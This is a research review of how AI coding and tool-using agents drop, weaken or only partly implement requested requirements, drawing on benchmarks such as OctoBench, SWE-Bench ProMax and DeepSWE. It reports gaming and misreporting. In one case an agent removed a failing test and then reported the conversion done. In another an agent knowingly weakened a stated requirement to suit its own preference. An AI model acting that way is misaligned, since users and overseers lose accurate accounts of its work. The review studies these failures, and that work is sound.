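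The first set of labels describes the code. The required feature was incorrect in 34.1% of cases, missing in 32.4%, incomplete in 18.1% and blocked by a fault elsewhere in 15.3%. Because incorrect code was the largest category, the paper's conclusion that omission matters more than faulty code holds only if incomplete features also count as omissions.

The second set describes the cause:

| Stage | Cause | Share |
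|---|---|---|
| Planning | Overlooked the requirement | 27.9% |
| Planning | Misread or oversimplified it | 22.2% |
| Planning | Chose an unsuitable architecture | 5.6% |
| Execution | Relied on another feature that had failed | 21.0% |
| Execution | Built only the main path | 12.5% |
| Execution | Could not solve a technical problem | 3.2% |
| Execution | Forgot the requirement or lost track of the plan | 1.9% |
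| Verification | Tested its own work inadequately | 5.7% |

Even if every forgotten requirement was also missing from the code, forgetting would explain at most about 6% of the missing features, so it is probably not the main reason requirements were dropped here. In the human experiments, people knew the final step but forgot it along the way, so a cue at the right moment could remind them. A shorter run or a better memory does not help an agent that never took up the requirement.

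The 12.5% of cases where the agent built only the main path are harder to classify. In the renamed-setting example, the alias might work for ordinary configuration files but fail when a file contains both the old and new names. Whether this is an omission depends on how finely the request is divided, as with the rename in only one module.

The 21.0% of failures that came from another feature are an example of clustered misses. The label does not show why the earlier feature failed, so some of these cases may also result from a planning oversight.

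### How far to trust the labels

Three graduate students independently assessed 546 requirements and agreed with the judge model on 76–84% of them, about as often as they agreed with each other (78–88%). They checked only whether the agent had implemented each requirement. Zeng and colleagues report no similar check for the causes, which are harder to establish.

A trajectory shows that an agent forgot a requirement when the agent writes it into its plan and never returns to it. But if the agent notices a requirement, doesn't write it down and later loses track of it, the trajectory looks the same as if the agent had overlooked it from the start. Forgetting is therefore especially hard to recognise, and its true share may be higher than 1.9%.

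Zeng and colleagues also use forgetting to explain one of their main results. They suggest that the single agent did worse than the developer and tester because it kept switching between coding and debugging, focused on local repairs and lost sight of the wider goals. That would be hard to reconcile with a 1.9% share for forgetting. The explanation also fits only one of the two models, since Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better as a single agent.

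The designer agent may have inflated the share of planning failures. The developer had both the designer's plan and the requirements document, but the researchers think it followed the plan where the two differed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the workflow with a designer accounted for about 42% of all requirements judged unmet. If the sample reflects this, much of the evidence about planning comes from the least successful of the three workflows.

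Still, the finding that agents overlook more requirements than they forget is fairly robust for projects of this size, since nearly half of the "overlooked" labels would have to be wrong to reverse it. It may not hold for much longer work, such as the three-day session in which an agent forgot to check the billing output, or for newer models that plan better.

### Following every rule in a coding task

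Coding agents also have to follow instructions that are not in the user's request. *OctoBench*, published at the ACL conference in July 2026, measures this with 217 tasks in 34 environments. The tasks run in three scaffolds (Claude Code, Kilo and Droid) and have 7,098 checklist items, about 33 per task.

The eight models met an average of 80% to 86% of the items, but they met every item in only 10% to 28% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on both measures. If its misses had been independent, it would have met every item in fewer than 1% of tasks with 33 applicable items. Its 28% rate suggests that misses cluster in the harder tasks, though the number of items also varies between tasks.

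The table shows how often two of the models met every item from each source in Claude Code.

| Source of the items | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 44.0% | 34.6% |
| Skill files (instructions for particular kinds of work) | 58.5% | 42.6% |
| User's request | 71.1% | 56.4% |
| Tool definitions | 74.0% | 51.6% |
| Repository policy file | 91.4% | 77.9% |
| All sources together | 28.4% | 14.8% |

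Claude Opus 4.5 did everything the user asked in 71% of tasks, but did so while following all the other rules in only 28%. The first figure is more relevant to whether an agent drops parts of a request. About 79% of the checklist items concern format, style and policy, and only 12.5% check whether the agent implemented something, so many of the failures are broken rules rather than missing work.

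The per-item rates may also make agents look more attentive than they are, because an agent can follow a rule by doing what it would have done anyway. *Harness-IF* tested this with 12 models in coding sessions. The models followed 72.1% to 85.9% of the rules overall, but every model did 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points worse on rules that went against its usual behaviour.

The all-requirements rate is very sensitive to errors by the judge. If a judge wrongly failed 2% of met items, an agent that met all 33 would get a perfect score only about half the time. Two experts agreed with the *OctoBench* judge on 81.5% of a sample of about 200 items, and with each other on 91%. Three judge models ranked the agents in almost the same order, so the agents' ranking is more reliable than their exact rates.

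In a further experiment, the researchers told four models which checks they had failed and had them try again. The share of tasks with every item met rose by 7 to 17 percentage points but stayed below 50% for all four. Models therefore can't be failing only because they overlook requirements, although judging errors and new mistakes on the second attempt could have caused some of the remaining failures.

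Most models also did worse in tasks with more turns, but Claude Opus 4.5 did not. Harder tasks tend to take more turns, so this is weak evidence that length itself causes the decline. *SkillForgeBench* (2026), which tests agents with and without skill files, found that success did not steadily rise or fall with run length.

### Parts left undone outside coding

An agent can understand and remember a request and still leave part of it undone because it hasn't discovered what the work involves. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to delete a payment card across several applications. The agent deleted the card in one application, assumed no other application stored it, and never looked. The paper describes a recurring pattern in which agents finish what they can with the tools they already know and do not check whether the task requires others. A todo list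 copied from the request would not have helped, because the request did not name the applications.

Jiang and colleagues examined 30 failed runs of GPT-5-mini in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday applications, and another 30 in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In 11 of the AppWorld failures and 8 of the ALFWorld failures, the agent acted without getting information it needed. In another 10 AppWorld failures and 20 ALFWorld failures, it already had the information but acted against it.

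The second group looks more like a memory problem, since the relevant information was often many steps back or inside a long tool response. Memory may matter more in these settings than in the software projects. But these shares are not directly comparable with the 1.9%, because the samples are small, a language model labelled the AppWorld failures, and the overlooked information was mostly about the environment.

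*ACCORD* adds a second agent that pauses the first before any action that changes something. The second agent reviews the run, gathers missing information and approves or rejects the action. Together with a prompt that encourages exploration, this raised GPT-5-mini's success on the harder AppWorld tasks from 42.0% to 62.6%. However, the check runs only when the first agent proposes a change. If that agent never proposes to delete the card in the second application, the check does not run there, so the overall gain does not show how well the method prevents omissions.

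*GuardianAgentBench* (2026), which tests tool-using agents in six domains, gives a better idea of how often agents leave out steps. For GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, 52–57% of failures were required tool calls that the agent never made. For DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, the share was 36–40%, and these models more often chose the wrong tool or repeated a call. The paper concludes that stronger models tend to make too few tool calls and weaker models tend to make wrong ones, but GPT-OSS-120B was among the weakest models overall.

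Customer service agents may not get the full request in the initial prompt, because customers often reveal what they want bit by bit. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, searched for simulated customers who make agents fail without making the task impossible. One of these customers treats each item as a separate matter and, when asked whether there is anything else, may answer only about the item under discussion.

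This exposed a failure that Xie and colleagues call a premature partial-match commit. Several items in one order need attention, but the customer has confirmed only one. The agent does not ask about the others before taking an action that it cannot undo or repeat, so they remain unresolved. The customer would have answered if the agent had asked.

In a related case, a customer wanted to change both the delivery address of an order and the laptop in it. The agent wrongly decided that the shop's policy allowed only one change and made the customer choose, so the laptop stayed the same. The agent made both changes for the benchmark's usual simulated customer, who asked for both earlier. Unlike with a false "Done", the customer knew that one change was missing.

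The selected customers lowered GPT-5.4's average score in all 12 settings, by 5.8 to 33.7 percentage points. Human reviewers checked 150 of the resulting failures and confirmed that the task was still valid in 148. The study does not show how often agents drop items in practice, because the researchers looked for customers who cause failures and then analysed a selected set of 139 cases.

### From 2025 to the latest models

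An earlier paper, *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025), combined the system prompts of 50 real agent applications, including the coding tool Cursor, with user requests. The resulting 707 instructions averaged 1,723 words and 11.9 requirements. The best model met every requirement for 27.2% of the instructions, and no model met more than 59.8% of the individual requirements.

Models had particular difficulty with requirements that applied only under a certain condition. No model met more than 41.5% of these, even though the test excluded any whose condition had not arisen. But Qi and colleagues scored single responses, so the test covers the instructions agents receive but not what happens over a whole run. GPT-4o did much of the judging, and it had passed many non-compliant answers in the writing tests, so the true rates may be lower.

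No newer scores on the same test appear to have been published, and Kutomanov still cited the 2025 result in October 2026. Other recent tests give some idea of progress. *ComplexIF* (2026) uses multi-turn conversations with many requirements. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models add features to existing software. The table shows the best rate of meeting all requirements on each test.

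| Test | Type of task | Best model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, May 2025 | Single response to an agent's instructions | QwQ-32B | 27.2% |
| *OctoBench*, July 2026 | Coding with rules from several sources | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.1% |
| *SkillForgeBench*, October 2026 | Agent tasks with skill files | Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.9% |
| Feng and colleagues, October 2026 | New features, all requested at once | GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% |
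| *ComplexIF*, November 2026 | Conversation, requirements a program can check | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.4% |

Recent models still often miss at least one requirement, though the rates do not form a trend because the tests differ in the number and kind of requirements. The gap between partial and full compliance also remains large. On *SkillForgeBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.7% when partial success counted and 40.9% when it had to meet every requirement. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the scores were 70.0% and 12.6%.

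Some of the differences between models probably come from training. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026), models scored close to the maximum for achieving the goal of a task, but several were 20 to 30 points behind the strongest models in following instructions. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), by a developer of coding models, says that when training did not explicitly cover instruction following, the model broke rules in the system message so often that more than half of its training tasks earned no reward, before anyone had evaluated the code.

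Feng and colleagues offer the most direct evidence on how current agents handle long software requests. They used 61 tasks with executable tests and gave each model the same requirements in three ways:

| How the agent received the requirements | Average of 12 models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 40.3% | 59.0% |
| In stages | 51.6% | 68.9% |
| In stages, with reports of failures | 64.1% | 72.1% |

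The comparison shows that the staged process as a whole helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a shorter list. Working in stages also gave the agents more attempts. Before each new request, the evaluator removed the requirements that already worked, so the agent could see from the message what was still missing.

Agents often made incomplete repairs after receiving reports of failures. Only 15.4% of failed stages passed all their tests within two corrections. When an agent fixed one requirement, another stated requirement remained unmet in 20.9% of cases. Of the requirements that had passed, 11.4% failed at a later check.

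In most of the final failures that Feng and colleagues describe, the agent tried to meet the requirement and failed, rather than leaving it out. In 75.3% of them, the agent either did not test the software the way a user would use it, or tested only a helper or a stand-in. In one example, a new routine for merging data passed the agent's own test, but the part of the program that users reached still ran the old code.

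## Changes that span many files: agents that edit some places and stop

A request with one requirement can still need edits in dozens of places. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from Betaflight, a flight controller for drones. Several of its configuration fields have misleading names. `motorPwmProtocol`, for example, stores the protocol for every kind of motor signal, not only PWM. A developer could ask an agent in one sentence to rename these fields, but the project's own change touched 62 files.

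One change can require many edits because code refers to other code by name. If a function gets a new name or an extra argument, every caller has to change, including the tests, along with the configuration files and documents that describe or mention the function. The person who asks for the change rarely lists these places. In the study of software built from scratch, agents often overlooked requirements stated in the document. In changes that span many files, the agent acts on the requirement but makes only some of the necessary edits.

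### How an agent finds the places

An agent usually starts with a text search, with a command such as `grep`. In the renaming example, it searches the repository for `timeout`, opens the files that contain the word, edits them and runs the tests. Failing tests can lead it to places it missed, but if the tests pass, nothing prompts it to search again.

A text search returns every line that contains the word, even if the line doesn't refer to the setting. If the repository also uses `timeout` for database connections, a careless bulk replacement would rename those uses too. The search also misses code that depends on the setting without naming it. Suppose the developer changes the setting's unit from seconds to milliseconds instead of renaming it. One module reads `timeout`, stores the value as `wait` and passes it to three other modules that don't contain the word `timeout`. All three now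 wait a thousand times too long.

*Multi-Agent Coordinated Rename Refactoring* (2026) describes a system that looks for indirect connections of this kind. Starting from the edited lines, it follows the dependencies between statements into other files. It also considers files in the same package, because these often change together. A language model filters out the irrelevant ones. The agents edit what they find and repeat the search from those edits until they find no new files.

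Another option is a language server, a program that analyses code for an editor. It can list the references to a function and leave out comments and unrelated functions with the same name. In a small preliminary study, *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, Xu (2026) compared this with text search by having Claude Opus 4.8 list every call to each of five functions in a Python library. All the places the model listed with the language server were real calls, compared with 76% with text search. But with either tool, the model found only about two-thirds of the actual calls.

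Xu concludes that the agent was not thorough enough. An incomplete index in the language server may also have contributed, since a fully indexed one did much better in Xu's later tests on renaming. In those tests, agents with text search completed every rename correctly, while agents with a basic language server missed a call in three-quarters of the tasks. Full indexing closed most of the gap. The rest remained because a rename also has to reach comments and text strings, which a language server does not count as references. The same is true of a setting's name in a manual. *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* (2026) recommends giving agents both tools, using the language server to find definitions and references and text search to find broad patterns.

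### The SWE-Bench ProMax tasks

Refactoring restructures code without changing what it does. To build a refactoring benchmark, Shi and colleagues searched public repositories for changes whose descriptions contained the word "refactor", collected 29,782, and kept 170 from 70 projects in seven programming languages. Experts rewrote each request to specify the change precisely and removed tests that would reject a valid solution or check something the request did not mention.

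The developers' own changes, which serve as the reference, touched an average of 11.5 source files and 262 lines. The largest task, from NASA's F' flight software, involves 244 files including tests. An agent solves a task only if its version passes every test. The table shows the share of tasks that each of six models solved in two scaffolds, the minimal mini-swe-agent and the more elaborate OpenHands.

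| Model | mini-swe-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.8% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.6% | 38.8% |
| GLM-5 | 22.9% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 20.6% | 36.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 26.5% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.5% | 19.4% |

All six models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, so current agents would probably score higher. The scaffold made a large difference for GPT-5.2, which averaged 25 steps per task in mini-swe-agent and 115 in OpenHands. It may have stopped too early in mini-swe-agent, although a step may not involve the same amount of work in both scaffolds.

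Shi and colleagues then compared the number of files that agents edited with the number in the reference changes, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. The two distributions were close for changes of up to about five files but diverged for larger ones. About 90% of the reference changes touched 20 files or fewer, while 90% of the agents' changes touched 10 or fewer. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main failure is incomplete refactoring, in which agents find and edit the core files but do not update outlying callers, configuration files, documentation and test data.

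### How much do missing files explain?

The conclusion is plausible, but the file counts do not establish it. They compare all the agents' changes with all the reference changes, not each agent's change with the reference for the same task. They also do not separate solved tasks from failed ones. Shi and colleagues do not report how many failures had each cause.

Large tasks cannot account for most of the failures. Only 30% of the tasks involve more than 10 files, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 61% of all tasks in its better scaffold and Kimi-K2.5 failed 67%. Even if both models failed every large task by missing files, more than half of their failures would have come from smaller tasks. An agent could still miss one file out of six in a smaller task, but there is little sign of this in the distributions.

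The scores also miss some omissions, because an agent can leave the documentation outdated and still pass every test.

Other studies provide more direct evidence. *RefactorPlatform* (2026) examined 414 failed runs on Python and Java projects. Some were on *RefactorBench* (Gautam, Garg and colleagues, 2025), an older set of multi-file changes to Python projects, and in 50.9% of those failures the agent made the local change correctly but did not update the code that depended on it. *SWE Atlas* (2026) checked whether the agent in each run had edited every file in the reference change, and even the best model missed places on a meaningful share of tasks.

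*SWE Atlas* also suggests that size alone may not predict these failures. Success fell as the required changes grew, but rose slightly for changes of more than 571 lines, many of which were mass renames. An agent can make the same mechanical edit in a hundred places with one command, but making a different edit in each of twenty places is probably harder.

Counting files can also hide omissions. In an example from *WideSWE* (2026), which tests changes across several repositories, an agent had to meet the same requirement in the Python and Ruby software development kits for Sentry, an error-monitoring service. It edited both repositories but missed some of the relevant integrations.

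Agents can miss files without giving up early. Shi and colleagues found that failed runs took more rounds than successful ones, and that agents facing large changes sometimes kept making and reverting edits without reaching any new files. As in other studies of long runs, the failed runs may have been longer simply because their tasks were harder.

In some benchmarks, tasks with more stated requirements also involve more files. *SWE-EVO* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 48 tasks, each of which was to turn one release of a Python project into the next. The release notes averaged about 2,400 words, and the reference changes touched an average of 21 files. GPT-5 did best, solving 17% of the tasks from the notes alone and 21% when it also had the linked discussions and proposed changes. It solved 65% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug reports where most fixes touch a single file.

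Pham and colleagues measured each task's difficulty by the number of pull requests it combined. A pull request is a proposed set of changes, usually for one feature or fix. Tasks that no agent solved had about 15 pull requests on average, while those that agents solved most often had fewer than two. Tasks with more pull requests have more requirements and involve more files, so this comparison can't show which of the two causes the failures.

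A judge model labelled over 60% of GPT-5's failures as misreading or ignoring the release notes. The judge saw only the last 20 turns of each run, so it was poorly placed to judge whether the agent had overlooked something at the start. The label also combines requirements the agent dropped with requirements it misunderstood.

### Twenty-six edits in sixteen files

Nashid, Ding and colleagues, in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025, revised 2026), tested four agents on 404 bugs whose original fixes changed at least two separate blocks of code. Among the bugs that none of the agents fixed, the most scattered was JacksonDatabind_103, from a Java library that converts data between JSON and Java objects. The developers' fix made similar edits in 26 places across 16 files. Among other things, it replaced `e.getMessage()`, which returns the text of an error, with the library's own `ClassUtil.exceptionMessage(e)`.

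None of the agents came close to covering the 16 files:

- Claude Code edited three of them.
- Codex edited four files, but only two were among the 16.
- Gemini CLI made 51 edits, all in one file.
- Qwen Code made 86 tool calls and produced no valid fix.

The agents could probably have found the places easily, since a text search for `getMessage` would have listed candidates, but they may not have realised that they needed to look. Their prompt contained a bug report and an instruction to make the failing tests pass, with no instruction to apply one change throughout the library. Nashid and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having the agent list every candidate location before it edits anything and then verify that it has dealt with each one.

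The fix for another bug, Closure_157, needed seven edits in three files. Claude Code and Codex each edited two of the files. Claude Code repaired all 12 failing tests, and Codex repaired 10. Two other tests then began to fail because the third file was still written for data in the old form. When a test of untouched code starts failing, that is a clue that the agent's change is incomplete.

### Finding every file and still failing

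Some bugs remained unfixed even when an agent edited every file in the developers' fix. Nashid and colleagues call this the localization–repair gap. Of the 404 bugs, 12 were not fixed by any of the four agents. For seven of those 12, at least one agent edited every file in the developers' fix, and for one of them, Astropy-7606, all four did. Seven of the 12 bugs needed changes in only one file.

But an agent can find the right file and still miss places inside it. The fix for Astropy-8707, a bug in a Python library for astronomy, edited six places in two files so that a function could accept both text and raw bytes. Three agents edited both files. They converted bytes to text where the data entered the function but did not update the comparisons further down, so the original test still failed and others broke. These agents located the bug completely by the file-based measure, although they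 left necessary edits undone. The gap therefore includes some omissions as well as faulty repairs.

An agent can also fix a bug without editing every file the developers changed. Claude Code fixed 375 of the 404 bugs but edited all of those files for only 267, so at least 108 of its fixes left out a file. For the bug Codec_13, the developers deleted one file and changed two others to handle a missing value safely. Claude Code added a check in a single file, and its version passed every test.

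This weakens the argument from file counts in *SWE-Bench ProMax*, because a change to fewer files may still be complete. Refactoring tasks allow fewer such shortcuts than bug reports do, because the request specifies how the code should be organised afterwards.

The best agent, Claude Code, did only modestly worse when the edits were more scattered. It fixed all 65 bugs confined to one method or class and 13 of the 15 most scattered ones. In a separate experiment on 82 bugs, Nashid and colleagues gave the two weaker agents, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, a tool for looking up classes and methods. With the tool, Gemini CLI edited every reference file for 48 bugs instead of 42 and fixed 47 instead of 39, while Qwen Code's fixes rose only from 24 to 26. Both agents also broke more tests on average with the tool than without it.

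### A record of the agent's own edits

*RefactorBench* made an earlier comparison between agents and a human. Its 100 tasks are smaller than those in *SWE-Bench ProMax*, averaging 4.3 files per reference solution. In results Gautam and colleagues published in March 2025, an agent running GPT-4 solved 22% of the tasks, while a proficient programmer with a standard development environment and five minutes per task solved 87%. No agent solved a task that required changes in more than six files.

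Finding the files was only part of the problem. GPT-4 solved 27% with more detailed instructions that named the files to edit. Even then, in about 44% of the tests that looked for a particular change, the agent had not edited the relevant file.

The scaffold contributed to these failures. It rejected any edit that introduced an error, but a change across several files often has to break the code temporarily. If the agent renames a function first, its callers fail until the agent updates them, and if it updates the callers first, they call a function that does not exist yet. The scaffold also showed the model only its last five observations, so the model could lose track of what it had already changed.

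Gautam and colleagues addressed the second problem by showing the model a summary of all its previous edits before each step. This raised the number of solved tasks by an average of 43.9% across the three versions of the instructions, and the number of individual changes completed by 71%. A 43.9% gain would raise a 22% success rate to about 32%. The summary helps an agent that forgets its edits, but it doesn't help the agent find places it missed. Current agents see much more of their own history, so the gain would probably be smaller today. When *RefactorPlatform* tested newer configurations in 2026, only 5% of its tasks were solved by none of them.

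### Files that human programmers overlook

Experienced programmers leave changes incomplete too. In *The Construction of an Empirical Dataset of Incomplete Software Changes*, Ramadhanty, Pârtachi and colleagues (2026) studied 17 Apache Software Foundation projects. They looked for bug reports that named the earlier work that caused the bug, then compared that change with the one that fixed it. They counted a file as overlooked if the fix edited it but the original change did not, even though the file existed at the time.

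By this definition, 45.7% of 2,428 bug-causing changes were incomplete. The sample includes only changes that caused a known bug, so this is not the rate for all changes. The definition may also count some complete changes as incomplete, since a later fix may edit another file for a different reason. Of the incomplete changes, 49.5% had missed one file and 89.4% had missed five or fewer. Claude Code missed 13 of 16 files in the Jackson bug, but that was one of the hardest cases in its study, and the Apache changes were already in the projects' code. The two sets of results therefore can't be used to tell whether people or agents overlook more.

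Ramadhanty and colleagues also tested a remedy based on co-change rules, which use the project's history to identify files that usually change when another file does. Suppose 50 past commits (saved sets of changes) changed `settings.py`, and 40 of those also changed `settings.md`, the manual page. The rule "if `settings.py` changes, so does `settings.md`" then has a confidence of 40/50, or 80%. If someone renames the setting and edits only `settings.py`, a tool can suggest checking the manual page. The rule doesn't require analyzing the code, so it can connect files that don't refer to each other.

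Such rules covered 69.7% of the overlooked files, but they also suggested many files that needed no change. The first 20 suggestions included, on average, about 27% of the overlooked files for a single commit and about 18% for a group of related commits. The 69.7% comes from rules based on all available commits. If those commits included the later fixes, the figure is too high, because the rules would have been based partly on the same fixes used to test them.

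A programmer may not want to check 20 files after every edit. An agent could do this more easily, though Ramadhanty and colleagues did not test agents. The rules would be least useful for new files, which have no history.

### The opposite risk: unneeded edits

An agent that searches more widely may also change things it should have left alone. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) measured this in 7,660 successful runs by 18 models in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* They divided each agent's change into blocks, undid one block at a time and reran the tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded.

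On SWE-bench Verified, about 11% of the agents' blocks of code were unneeded, compared with 14% in the developers' own fixes. On DeepSWE, which has longer tasks, the figures were about 20% and 22%. Agents did 4.5 percentage points worse than developers under a stricter check on SWE-bench Verified, so the two seem roughly comparable. The typical model's change was more than twice as long as the developers', but on SWE-bench Verified, tests and documentation made up about three-quarters of the extra edits. In 89% of the unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues examined, the code changed how the program behaved.

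These figures cover only successful runs, and the method can miss requirements that the tests don't check. In the renaming example, the existing tests pass with or without the alias, so the alias would look unneeded even though the developer asked for it.

Goel and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to remove unneeded code automatically. They removed 67% of it using only tests an agent would have. But more than half of the blocks they removed were needed, and 11% of the changes no longer solved the task. Asking the model to justify each part of its own change broke fewer solutions (1.8%) but found only 36% of the unneeded code.

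Repeatedly asking an agent to improve its work also has a drawback. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), agents received the same kind of refactoring request over several turns. They sometimes edited the code in the same turn that they said it needed no further change, and sometimes undid and redid their own edits. A developer who keeps telling an agent to look for missed places may therefore keep getting edits after there is nothing left to fix.

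## Requirements the agent considered and then weakened

An agent sometimes knows a requirement, thinks of a way to meet it, and then settles for an approach that doesn't. This differs from the case of an agent that edits 3 files out of 16, which may not know that the other 13 need a change. In November 2026, Ruixin Wang and Tianyi Zhang of Purdue University named this behavior "specification satisficing" and tested a remedy in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*. The word "satisficing" comes from Herbert Simon's 1950s work on people who take an option because it is good enough.

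### Three conditions and four kinds of reason

Wang and Zhang count a case as specification satisficing if it meets three conditions:

- The agent considered a choice that meets the requirement as the task description states it.
- It committed to another choice that does not.
- It accepted that other choice, because the choice does meet the requirement under the agent's own assumptions.

The agent made these four kinds of assumptions while working, and the task description does not support them. The examples in the table apply them to the renamed setting, whose old name must keep working as an alias.

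| Reason | What the agent concludes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reinterpretation | The requirement can mean something else | "Keep working" only means that the program still starts |
| Narrowed scope | Some of the cases it covers will not arise | Nobody uses both names in one file, so the alias can ignore that case |
| Lowered standard | A weaker version is good enough | A line in the manual can tell users to edit their files |
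| Perceived conflict | It clashes with another requirement | The alias needs a new function argument, so it has to go |

The agent omits the alias in the last example, but in the others it writes something, so a search for missing work may find nothing.

Wang and Zhang distinguish specification satisficing from gaming a score because the agent cannot see the tests that decide whether it succeeded. The agents in *Building to the Test*, by contrast, could see their test scores and work towards them.

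### The fields that the agent should have preserved

The main example comes from cattrs, a Python library that converts dictionaries into objects. The task was to make the library handle partly valid input. If some fields fail to convert, the library should convert the others and return a record of both groups. A method called `refine` should then accept new data and, according to the task description, fix the failed fields "while preserving structured fields", meaning the ones that had already converted.

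Suppose field `a` converts while `b` and `c` fail. The user then calls `refine` with a value for `b` and a different value for `a`. The method should fix `b`, leave `a` alone and still list `c` as failed. An agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash dealt with this requirement as follows:

1. It considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which meets the requirement.
2. It saw a drawback. The new data has no value for `c`, so `c` would lose its original error. The agent wanted to keep that error, although the task did not ask for this.
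3. It turned to merging the whole original input with the new data. This keeps the error, but the new value of `a` can overwrite the old one.
4. It wrote in its reasoning that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". It decided to read the requirement as saying only that the converted fields remain in the result.
5. It implemented the merge. Two of the 69 tests failed, so the task counted as failed.

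The agent gave up a stated requirement for its own preference, although it could have satisfied both. In a run with Wang and Zhang's method, it kept the original input and applied new data only to the failed fields. That version preserved `a` and the error for `c`, and passed all 69 tests. But the same model solves about half of the benchmark's tasks without help, so a second ordinary attempt might also have passed.

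*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a session in which an agent seems to have lowered its standard for completing a task. The agent had to convert a project's integration tests. It removed a failing test, reasoned that most of the core functionality remained intact, and reported the tests as converted.

### Asking the agent for advice

Wang and Zhang's method, SATISFIX, interrupts the agent once, just before it writes code. By then the agent has made many of its choices but has not built anything on them. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) describes the risk of waiting longer. An agent may stick to its first reading of a task, and its work can look coherent even if that reading is wrong.

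The scaffold sends three messages:

1. The first claims to come from the maintainers who wrote the task description and may revise it. The agent has to list each place where it concluded that a requirement could be handled differently from the text, with its choice and its reason.
2. The second admits that the maintainers did not send the first message, apologises, and states that the task has not changed. The agent now has to list alternatives to each reported choice and plan how to check it against the description and the code, without deciding anything yet.
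3. The third tells the agent to carry out the plan, settle each choice and complete the task.

If the agent reports nothing, the scaffold only corrects the false claim and tells it to finish the task.

The false claim gives the agent a reason to report a choice it has already accepted. An agent trying to complete a task has no reason to report such a choice, because it doesn't consider it a mistake. If it is helping to improve the description, it can mention the choice without calling it a mistake. In the cattrs run, the agent reported that merging "violates a strict reading" of the requirement, called the wording ambiguous and described merging as the simplest implementation. When it had to check the choice, it reread the wording and concluded that `refine` must not disturb the converted fields.

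Wang and Zhang did not measure whether the false message affects how the agent treats later messages. They also did not test an honest version, in which a developer really wants to know where the description is unclear.

### Results on 113 tasks

DeepSWE consists of 113 long software engineering tasks. Wang and Zhang ran GPT-5.6-Luna on all of them with SATISFIX and with three older methods in which a model corrects its own work:

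- In *Self-Refine* (2023), the model comments on its output and revises it, over several rounds.
- DeCRIM, which Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM*, introduced, has the model split the request into a list of requirements, check its output against each one and revise where a check fails.
- In *ProgCo* (2025), the model writes a program to verify its output and revises if the verification fails.

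The table gives the averages over four runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Method | Tasks solved | Standard deviation | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified agent | 44.25% | 2.98 | $0.64 |
| DeCRIM | 44.25% | 2.61 | $0.65 |
| Self-Refine | 46.24% | 3.98 | $2.02 |
| ProgCo | 46.24% | 1.82 | $0.81 |
| SATISFIX | 50.22% | 2.64 | $0.90 |

The gain over the unmodified agent is 5.97 percentage points, or about seven tasks. Chance can easily produce a gain of a few points. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on a 500-task benchmark, and the best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. By their calculation of how many runs it takes to detect a given improvement, four runs per method are about enough for a gain of 6 points at the spreads in the table. Confirming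 the 4-point lead over Self-Refine would take about a dozen. The improvement over the unmodified agent is probably real, but the lead over the other methods is less certain.

Other models also scored higher with SATISFIX. On DeepSWE, again over four runs, it raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 53.32% to 57.08% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 42.26% to 47.79%. In the OpenHands scaffold, GPT-5.6-Luna's score rose from 46.90% to 51.33%. Wang and Zhang also tested five models on the 642 tasks of SWE-bench Pro, and all five improved, by 0.16 to 3.27 points. On the 51 hardest tasks the average gain was 7.06 points, but that is fewer than four tasks per model, apparently from a single run each.

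SATISFIX beat the unmodified agent in all nine of these comparisons (counting the 51 hard tasks as part of the full set), which would be unlikely if it had no effect, though no single margin is decisive. It may help stronger models less. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Luna is the fastest and most cost-efficient of three models, and Sol is the flagship. Wang and Zhang did not test Sol as the coding agent.

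To find out which part of the method helps, they removed one part at a time. Each figure here comes from one run.

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full method | 49.6% (56 tasks) |
| Direct question, without the adviser role | 43.4% (49) |
| Report only, without the recheck | 47.8% (54) |
| Ordinary self-review at the same point | 44.2% (50) |
| Unmodified agent | 43.4% (49) |

Wang and Zhang conclude that both the report and the recheck contribute. The evidence for the recheck is a difference of two tasks, which is well within the variation between identical runs. The evidence for the adviser role is more convincing, at seven tasks, but two single runs could differ that much by chance.

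### Why rereading the task did not help

DeCRIM made the agent check the requirements one by one, but did no better than the unmodified agent. It also took about as many steps, 47.9 against 49.0. Fixing many problems would have taken more steps, so the agent probably judged nearly every requirement met.

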